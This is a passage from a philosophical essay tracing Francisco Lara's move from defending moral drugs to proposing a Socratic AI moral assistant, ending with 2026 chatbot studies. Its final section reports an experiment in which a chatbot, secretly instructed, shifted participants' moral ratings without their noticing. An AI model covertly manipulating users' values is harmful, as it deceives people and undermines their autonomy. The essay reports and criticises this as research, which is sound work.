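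The other reason concerns what Lara calls a person's life story. Beliefs and character change all the time, but people need to fit the changes into a coherent account of who they are, and a sudden biological change could make that impossible. As evidence, Lara cites studies of patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for deep brain stimulation. Some struggled to adopt a new self-image, and some became depressed because they felt alienated from their new identities.

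This evidence comes from brain surgery, so it is of little use for judging the drugs Lara used to defend, such as a nasal spray that wears off or an antidepressant that takes weeks to work. A religious conversion or the birth of a child can also change someone suddenly and deeply without any technology, and people often feel that the values they acquired this way are more truly their own.

The argument also has an internal problem. Lara says the broken life story undermines the second condition of self-determination, but he had defined that condition as resolve and self-control, which some treatments would strengthen. If the drug worked for Ann, the weak-willed philosophy professor in his 2017 article, she would meet the condition better than before.

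### Two replies

Lara considers two replies to his argument. Savulescu and Persson imagine a pill that "clarifies the view" a selfish person has of other people. The person would still have to make an effort to deliberate and learn, but with a fuller understanding of what is at stake. Other philosophers make similar claims for treatments that improve impulse control or weaken emotions that interfere with moral judgement, such as racial aversion. If they are right, a drug could make someone more autonomous.

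Lara does not deny this, but he answers that such treatments will not be possible in the near future because they would require "fine-tuning" emotions to suit each person and situation. Without that precision, he says, a treatment might leave people unable to respond to a grave injustice with appropriate anger. In 2016 he had considered much the same worry about SSRIs and decided that the gain in peace would outweigh it.

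Lara had set out to show that altering motives undermines self-determination, an objection that would hold however good the drugs became. In this answer, he concedes that a good enough drug might not undermine it, and objects instead that nobody has such a drug. On this point, he returns from an argument about autonomy to the argument from ignorance that he and Deckers made in 2019.

The other reply is that even if people lost some autonomy, the greater well-being of everyone they treated better could make up for it. Lara expressly declines to assess this and asks instead whether artificial intelligence could bring the same benefits without the loss. If it could, the trade-off would hardly matter, but an assistant that did not yet exist would have to change conduct as effectively as the drugs were supposed to. The trade-off is the central question for a philosopher trained in consequentialism,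 yet Lara leaves it open and still concludes that moral bioenhancement is "unviable".

### Education and drugs compared again

In 2016 and 2017, Lara argued that drugs were no worse for autonomy than moral education. By 2021, he was treating education as a model of how to respect autonomy, and drugs as the opposite.

The two claims are compatible because Lara is talking about different kinds of education. In 2017 he was thinking mainly of children, whose educators choose for them, while in 2021 he limited the comparison to education at advanced ages. An adult in a seminar takes a more active part than one who swallows a pill. But a child who learns to share because a parent scolds them is about as passive as the person taking the pill, and most people brought up this way become autonomous adults.

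The old argument therefore still holds in a limited form, since it shows that values can become a person's own even if they first acquired them without reasoning. The new argument gives adults a reason to prefer methods that engage their reasoning when such methods work. Parents cannot choose these methods with a small child, so the comparison with childhood does not justify bypassing the judgement of an adult who can use it. But a reason to prefer therapy or discussion is a weaker objection to a drug than a reason to think that the drug destroys autonomy.

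The hardest case for the new argument is a reversible drug that someone chooses after careful thought. Suppose Ann reflects on her principles, concludes that her impulsiveness keeps her from living by them, and takes a drug whose effects last a few hours. She has done the reasoning Lara asks for, though before taking the drug. She can judge the results the next day and stop if she dislikes them. This gives her most of what Lara values in therapy, including the chance to withdraw.

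Ann still lacks some of it. In therapy, she could accept one change and reject another, while a drug might make her more patient and also dull her anger. A drug could also affect the judgement she uses to assess it. If oxytocin has made someone more trusting, they may see nothing wrong with that. Ann can reduce this risk by waiting until the drug has worn off to decide whether to continue, and by asking friends what they have noticed.

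Andrea, the free rider from the same article, asks for SSRIs because cheating has got her into trouble, and she may agree to take them without endorsing the sense of fairness they are supposed to produce. Lara's new objection is a good argument against giving people new values by chemical means, as in Andrea's case, but it fails against helping them act on values they already hold, as in Ann's.

### A change without an explanation

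Neither the 2019 article nor the 2021 article on the virtual assistant explains why Lara changed his mind. In 2021 he criticises the supporters of moral bioenhancement without mentioning that he had been one of them or discussing his earlier comparison with education.

Lara comes closest to explaining this change in the introduction to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection he and Deckers edited in 2023. They recall that when they began working together in 2017, both had long been interested in biotechnological enhancement and "saw significant problems" with it. This is true of Lara, who by the summer of 2017 thought the free-rider objection was unanswerable. But they don't mention that less than a year earlier he had called the safe use of moral drugs an ethical requirement, or that even in his last article of 2017 he found nothing wrong with oxytocin in itself.

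The order of events suggests why Lara changed his approach, though he does not give this explanation himself. The free-rider problem had left him with no acceptable way to use the drugs widely, and he was already working on a project to use computers to correct the drugs' faults. An assistant that improved people's reasoning could work without the drugs and would not make its users easy for free riders to exploit. The argument from self-determination came later and gave him a more general reason for the change.

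### Offenders and the return of compulsion

Lara never gave up on biomedical treatment for everyone. In October 2018, the same month he and Deckers submitted their article on the Socratic assistant, he gave two conference talks on moral bioenhancement. One was about psychopathic offenders, and the other was about whether moral bioenhancement would lead to the decline of utilitarianism. Both became articles in 2021.

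In *Biomejora moral de delincuentes psicópatas. Tecnologías y aspectos éticos*, Lara (2021) examines whether drugs and brain stimulation could help offenders with severe psychopathy. He attributes their crimes largely to a lack of empathy, poor control of their emotions and a disregard for consequences. He cites estimates that psychopaths make up 0.2% to 6% of the general population but 15% to 47% of prisoners. He also cites a study in which they reoffended three times as often as other offenders.

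His test is whether a treatment is "open", meaning that it gives people the abilities they need to choose values for themselves. A closed treatment instead tries to instil particular values. He concludes that only some treatments will pass, but that it will be just to use those to give psychopaths the biological mechanisms that allow other people to be basically autonomous. The article appeared in June 2021, the same month as his argument that changing motives biologically undermines autonomy.

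In December, Lara (2021) asked in *Moral bioenhancements and the future of utilitarianism* whether utilitarians should accept neurotechnology that removes some limits on human abilities. Critics had long complained that utilitarianism is too demanding. Its defenders replied that, because of those limits, people will do more good by habitually following certain rules than by trying to act as utilitarians. Lara also asks how much of this defence would survive if utilitarians accepted the technology. For example, a utilitarian may allow parents to favour their own children because few people could care equally about everyone's, but a parent whose sympathies had been enhanced might lose that excuse.

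In 2023 Lara went further and considered treating offenders without their consent. He uses a form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest freedom for all. Like the utilitarians he had written about, he thinks people should usually follow firm rules. He compares three rules for safe treatments that might rehabilitate prisoners: forbid them, allow them with consent, or impose them.

He prefers allowing treatment with consent to banning it because successful treatment would free prisoners sooner and protect their potential victims. He also prefers it to forced treatment, which would take away the freedom to decide what kind of person to be. He considers this freedom more important than the freedom of movement that prison takes away. He thinks compulsion is unnecessary anyway for most prisoners because education can work, and cites reoffending rates of as much as 60% in the United States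 and no more than 20% in Norway.

He then makes an exception for some severely psychopathic offenders. He thinks the state may impose a safe and open treatment on them if it can rehabilitate them and education cannot. He has in mind treatments such as drugs to reduce aggression and oxytocin to increase empathy. He argues that such treatments could make these offenders more autonomous by helping them control their impulses and understand the harm they do.

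This is a large exception for Lara, who refused in 2017 to sacrifice autonomy and in 2021 called imposed moral change inadmissible. He can reply that severe psychopaths lack the autonomy that compulsion would otherwise violate, and that the treatment also protects other people. But part of his case is that potential victims gain more freedom than the offender loses, so he accepts, for one group, the kind of trade-off he declined to assess in 2021.

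His claim about autonomy is also difficult to apply to someone who refuses treatment. Lara says that a psychopath who acts on impulse does not really want to break the law, because he would prefer to avoid the consequences. A prisoner who refuses might answer that he knows what he wants better than Lara does. The proposal also requires a reliable way to diagnose psychopathy, which Lara assumes for the sake of argument, though he admits that current methods are unreliable. He still relies on the 2005 oxytocin trust experiment, without mentioning that the much larger test in 2020 had failed to reproduce its main result.

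The exception also conflicts with his earlier argument for oxytocin, which depended on denying any morally important difference between therapy and enhancement. In 2023 he says that treating psychopaths is acceptable partly because it resembles therapy, bringing them closer to normal levels of empathy and self-control. If that difference matters, his 2017 argument for giving oxytocin to healthy people fails. If it doesn't, he has to explain why he would force a treatment on a prisoner but refuse it to healthy people who want better control of their impulses.

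## 2019 to 2026: how the earlier work shaped the Socratic assistant

Other philosophers had already proposed using artificial intelligence to improve people morally. Lara and Deckers sort these proposals by how much of the thinking they leave to the machine, and reject those that leave the most to it.

### Machines that decide and machines that advise

In exhaustive enhancement, the machine decides what is right and people obey. A brain implant might steer their behaviour, or a political system might punish them for disobeying the machine. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory to build in, that designers make mistakes, and that hardware malfunctions. They also doubt that a computer can be a moral agent. A society that obeyed one would stop making moral progress, just as a machine built in the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views on slavery.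 Its citizens would also lose the skill of judging for themselves.

Lara and Deckers's doubt that a computer could be a moral agent has held up less well than their other objections. They imagine a man called Geoff, who has always eaten mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look like them. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it could only apply criteria that someone had specified in advance. This describes older rule-based programs better than today's language models, which can recognise that the animals' speech matters morally without having a rule about it. Lara and Deckers would reply that moral judgement also requires emotional sensitivity. But their case against obeying a machine doesn't need this argument, since people would lose practice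 in judging even if the machine judged well.

In auxiliary enhancement, the machine gives advice based on the user's own values, and the user may reject it. Savulescu helped propose two versions. In the one he proposed with Hannah Maslen, the user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. In the other, proposed with Alberto Giubilini, the user chooses among ready-made advisers. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic, for example, could choose one designed by Catholic experts. It would recommend what a fully informed and disinterested observer with Catholic values would.

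Lara and Deckers object that users have little to do after choosing their values. Users need not understand how the advice follows from those values, so they might decide no better than before if the machine broke down. Users are also unlikely to question values that a seemingly reliable machine keeps applying, and Savulescu and Maslen admitted that their system might encourage deference. Savulescu could answer that unwelcome advice makes users think, because it gives them a reason to change how they ranked their values. Lara and Deckers offer no data on how often that would happen.

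Their complaint about passive users came two years before Lara made passivity a main argument against moral drugs. He seems to have developed the argument for machines first and then applied it to bioenhancement, his earlier subject, though he doesn't say so.

### Six functions and one dilemma

In Socratic enhancement, the user proposes an answer, the machine questions it, and the user decides. Lara and Deckers compare the machine to Socrates as a midwife, who helps other people give birth to their own ideas. They give it six functions:

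- Empirical support: checking the factual claims behind a judgement.
- Conceptual clarity: pointing out when a word has several meanings.
- Logic: exposing fallacies and contradictions, and asking what ultimate criterion lies behind the user's judgements.
- Ethical plausibility: presenting the main theoretical positions, and warning users when they depart sharply from common opinion.
- Personal limitations: warning that tiredness, hunger, hormones, heat or noise may be affecting the user's judgement.
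- Execution: advising on how to carry out the decision.

An invented case shows how these might work together. Marta discovers that Luis, a friend in her department, has been padding his expenses. She decides to say nothing because she thinks friends should be loyal and nobody is getting hurt. The assistant asks how she knows that nobody is getting hurt. She checks and finds that the department has cancelled a trainee's trip because the travel money ran out. The assistant then asks what she means by loyalty, and she realises that covering up for Luis is different from caring what happens to him.

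Next, the assistant reminds Marta that last year she wanted another colleague disciplined for the same thing because, she said, rules apply to everyone. It asks why friendship should make a difference. It sets out how a consequentialist, a deontologist and a defender of special duties to friends might answer, and mentions that most people would expect her at least to speak to Luis. It also points out that she has slept only four hours. The next morning, Marta decides to give Luis a week to repay the money before she reports him, and the assistant helps her plan the conversation.

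Marta has made her own decision, but the method is less neutral than Lara and Deckers intend. They want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring any moral theory, yet they also want it to press users for a single criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties and no master principle for ranking them. If Marta said that friendship and fairness both matter and that neither reduces to the other, Ross would accept her answer, but the assistant would keep asking for something more basic.

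### What came from the work on drugs

Lara and Deckers take the warnings about sleep, hormones and noise from Savulescu and Maslen's 2015 chapter. Lara had already used that chapter in 2016, when he suggested computers as a way to make up for the faults of the drugs. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy* (2024), Lara and Blanca Rodríguez-López name serotonin and oxytocin among the substances whose alteration can hinder moral deliberation, and cite Lara's 2017 paper on oxytocin in support. The assistant would now monitor a hormone that Lara had once wanted to give people.

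The link with the cognitive correctors of 2016 is an inference. Lara had wanted people on oxytocin to judge the same kind of action consistently, regardless of whom it affected, and the question about Marta's other colleague encourages the same consistency. But he and Deckers don't cite the 2016 article, and any ethics teacher might ask that question. The best evidence for a connection is the Granada project, which planned to use computers for much the same purpose as the correctors.

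In 2021, Lara names a different source for the assistant's neutrality, an article by Schaefer and Savulescu about procedural enhancement, which means improving how people reason without telling them what to conclude. His 2017 search for requirements that all the main theories could accept had a similar purpose but was more demanding, because it required a treatment to lead to fewer extreme harms. The assistant has no such test, so it could leave a user with a view that is consistent, well-informed and cruel. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail the tests of consistency, clarity and factual support. A racist whose views rest on false beliefs would probably fail them, but an egoist who makes no factual mistakes is less likely to.

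In 2021 Lara also published his old and new positions together in *Más (que) humanos* ("More (than) human"), a collection he edited with Savulescu. According to Rueda's critical note on the book, *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* (2023), the part on moral enhancement opens with a translation of Lara's 2017 defence of oxytocin and closes with one of the 2019 article on the Socratic assistant.

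### Empathy without the hormone

Lara remained interested in empathy but turned to virtual reality. In *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, Rueda and Lara (2020) discuss headsets that let people see and move as an avatar, a digital figure that may differ from them in age, sex or skin colour. They prefer this to immersive films designed to provoke an emotional response, because such emotions favour people close to us and leave viewers open to manipulation.

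Rueda and Lara call this use of virtual reality "humbly promising", but the experiments they review had mixed results. People who had experienced colour blindness through an avatar spent twice as long helping colour-blind people as those who had only imagined it. White participants with black avatars showed less implicit racial bias, and in one study the effect lasted at least a week. But when the virtual scene was a job interview, white participants with black avatars showed more bias. In an eight-week study of attitudes to homeless people, virtual reality produced more positive attitudes than traditional exercises did, but about the same amount of empathy.

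They themselves compare virtual reality to oxytocin and warn that it will presumably share many of the hormone's limitations, since oxytocin's effects vary with the person and the situation. As a remedy, they propose that people never rely on empathy alone and instead develop "reason-guided empathy", similar to Persson and Savulescu's idea that reason should discipline empathy. People should train it towards those they find hard to empathise with, and only where it helps them decide well. A judge, for instance, should not be encouraged to empathise with the accused she is about to sentence.

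When Lara made virtual reality part of the assistant's method in 2021, he narrowed its purpose to training cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks and feels, so that the assistant would stay neutral. Cognitive empathy need not include any desire to help, so a swindler would find the training useful. This invites the objection that Savulescu had raised to the 2017 requisites, that a sadist can imagine a victim's pain without becoming any less sadistic.

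### Getting people to act

In 2017 Lara had used Hume to argue that reason alone does not move people, so he needed to explain how an assistant limited to reasoning could change anyone's conduct. He and Deckers answer that a good argument can change what people feel, and that virtual reality can show them more vividly how their choices affect distant people. They also expect people to take more pride in a decision they reach themselves.

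Hume could accept much of this, because on his view beliefs direct the desires people already have. Someone who cares about strangers and learns that a small donation would save one may well give. But the argument works only if the person already has some concern for others. Of the imagined patients of 2017, the assistant would help Peter most, because it can question his excuses for not joining in good causes. It would do much less for the weak-willed Ann, who already knows what she ought to do, or for Paul, who would start a fight before the assistant could question him.

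Lara also gave up one of his suggestions for motivating users. In 2019 he and Deckers had expected people to trust an assistant more if its language suited their personality and emotional state. By 2021 he had rejected such designs because they could make users dependent or easy to manipulate. He wanted an assistant with no human or animal form, and thought people would get used to its coldness as they had to shopping online.

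In the 2024 article on nudges, Lara cautiously returned to influencing motives. A nudge influences people through a small change in how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or substantially changing the incentives. The assistant might remind Ann of a commitment she made last month, relying on her wish to appear consistent. It might also show her a coloured traffic light when she is too tired to decide well.

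Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López ask whether a nudge serves aims other than the user's own, whether the user can easily see its purpose, and whether the user can easily resist it. Traffic lights and reminders of past statements do well on these tests. A Socratic assistant is supposed to encourage doubt, but Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López reject subtly worded questions that push users towards it, because users would notice the wording too late or not at all.

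Lara had been warier in 2021, when he worried that nudges driven by machine learning would be too opaque for anyone to monitor. In 2024, he and Rodríguez-López answer that users need to understand what a nudge means, but not the algorithm behind it. This works for a plain reminder, but it is less reassuring if the software has learned which reminders a particular user finds hardest to ignore. Lara and Rodríguez-López concede that some people will find motivational nudges harder to resist than others do, so the assistant's designers would first have to study each user's psychology. They would also let the assistant tell users when they are doing better than other people, which may keep them practising but seems an odd way to teach morality.

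### Free riders and people who won't take part

The assistant largely avoids the free-rider objection that had defeated Lara's case for oxytocin. Someone who reasons better about whom to trust can still refuse to help a cheat, and may recognise the cheat sooner.

But selfish people still have little reason to volunteer. Lara admits that the assistant will appeal only to people who at least partly share Socrates's belief that an unexamined life is not worth living, and that many users won't enjoy having their beliefs refuted. It would therefore mostly help people who already reflect on their conduct, and would do nothing about the malicious few who worried Persson and Savulescu. A free rider who did use it might only learn to defend cheating more skilfully. The assistant is thus a limited remedy, though Lara no longer has to fear that each new volunteer makes selfishness more advantageous.

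### Rueda's criticisms

Jon Rueda, Lara's co-author on virtual reality, was a doctoral researcher at Granada when he wrote his note on *Más (que) humanos*. He agrees that human moral psychology is flawed, but points out that AI also has biases and makes mistakes, which he thinks supporters of moral AI enhancement have largely ignored. Rueda credits Lara with acknowledging in 2021 that human error could lead to faulty programming. Lara and Deckers had already discussed programming errors in 2019, but only as an objection to exhaustive enhancement.

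A Socratic assistant can mislead people too. If it had wrongly told Marta that the trainee's trip had nothing to do with the expenses, she would have kept quiet with more confidence than before. As a safeguard, Lara would let users interrupt the dialogue at any time to ask where a piece of information comes from and what authority it has. That would help Marta check a doubtful fact, but it wouldn't protect her if the assistant's choice of questions was biased.

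Rueda also thinks that concentrating on individual moral skills is a mistake. A hospital distributing scarce organs needs to decide ethically, whether or not the process makes its doctors better reasoners. Governments could also use artificial intelligence to consider citizens' moral views on a disputed technology. Lara can accept these uses, because he rejects auxiliary systems only as a way of making people morally better. But a consequentialist should hesitate to rank a system that trains its users above one that helps a hospital save more lives.

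In an interview with Nautilus, Rueda nevertheless called the Socratic assistant more promising than systems that recommend a course of action, though he worried that people might come to depend on such technology and lose their moral skills. He said nobody had developed the assistant commercially, but some companies had contacted Lara about it.

### Experiments with chatbots

Lara has since continued to work on autonomy. The University of Granada lists his project AutAI, on protecting and enhancing autonomy in recommender systems, robotics and virtual reality. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2024 article on recommender systems and autonomy, and a 2025 article arguing that vague appeals to dignity can be counterproductive in AI ethics. Meanwhile, other researchers have begun to test how conversations with chatbots affect people's moral views.

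They can do so because advances in technology have made two of Lara's doubts outdated. In 2021 he thought human teachers were much better at conversation, and he expected the assistant to be too expensive for many people at first. Chatbots now converse fluently, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

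Teng and colleagues analysed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

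| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were statistically significant after the persuasive conversations but not in the control condition. The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation.

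The experiment supports Lara and Deckers's belief that conversation with a machine can change people's values. But it also shows that the change need not be an improvement, since the chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, though equal ratings are only indirect evidence of this. If users cannot tell a neutral assistant from one with an agenda, Lara's promise of neutrality depends on whoever writes the instructions.

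People may also change how they rate an act without changing how they behave. Even participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts shifted less consistently than their ratings of how immoral those acts were. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) likewise treats influence on real-world decisions as a separate question from influence on abstract dilemmas.

Some evidence suggests that artificial intelligence can improve moral reasoning, at least during a discussion. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) measured how well people in group discussions supported or qualified their moral claims. Groups with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.76 for groups without one. Groups with a contrarian AI scored 0.77, which was not a significant difference. Contradicting people is different from questioning them, but the result suggests that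 a Socratic assistant will need to do more than disagree. A higher score means only that people gave more reasons or qualifications, which may not have led them to better conclusions.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares personas for a moral assistant. Its Socratic persona was strong in some functions and weak in others, and the study recommends using it only when people ask to explore their values. It recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" as the default, partly because the Socratic persona risks leaving users emotionally disconnected. Lara would have to reject that default, since a model of virtue comes with views about how to live. He had also considered the objection that a cold assistant might put people off, and answered that they would get used to it.
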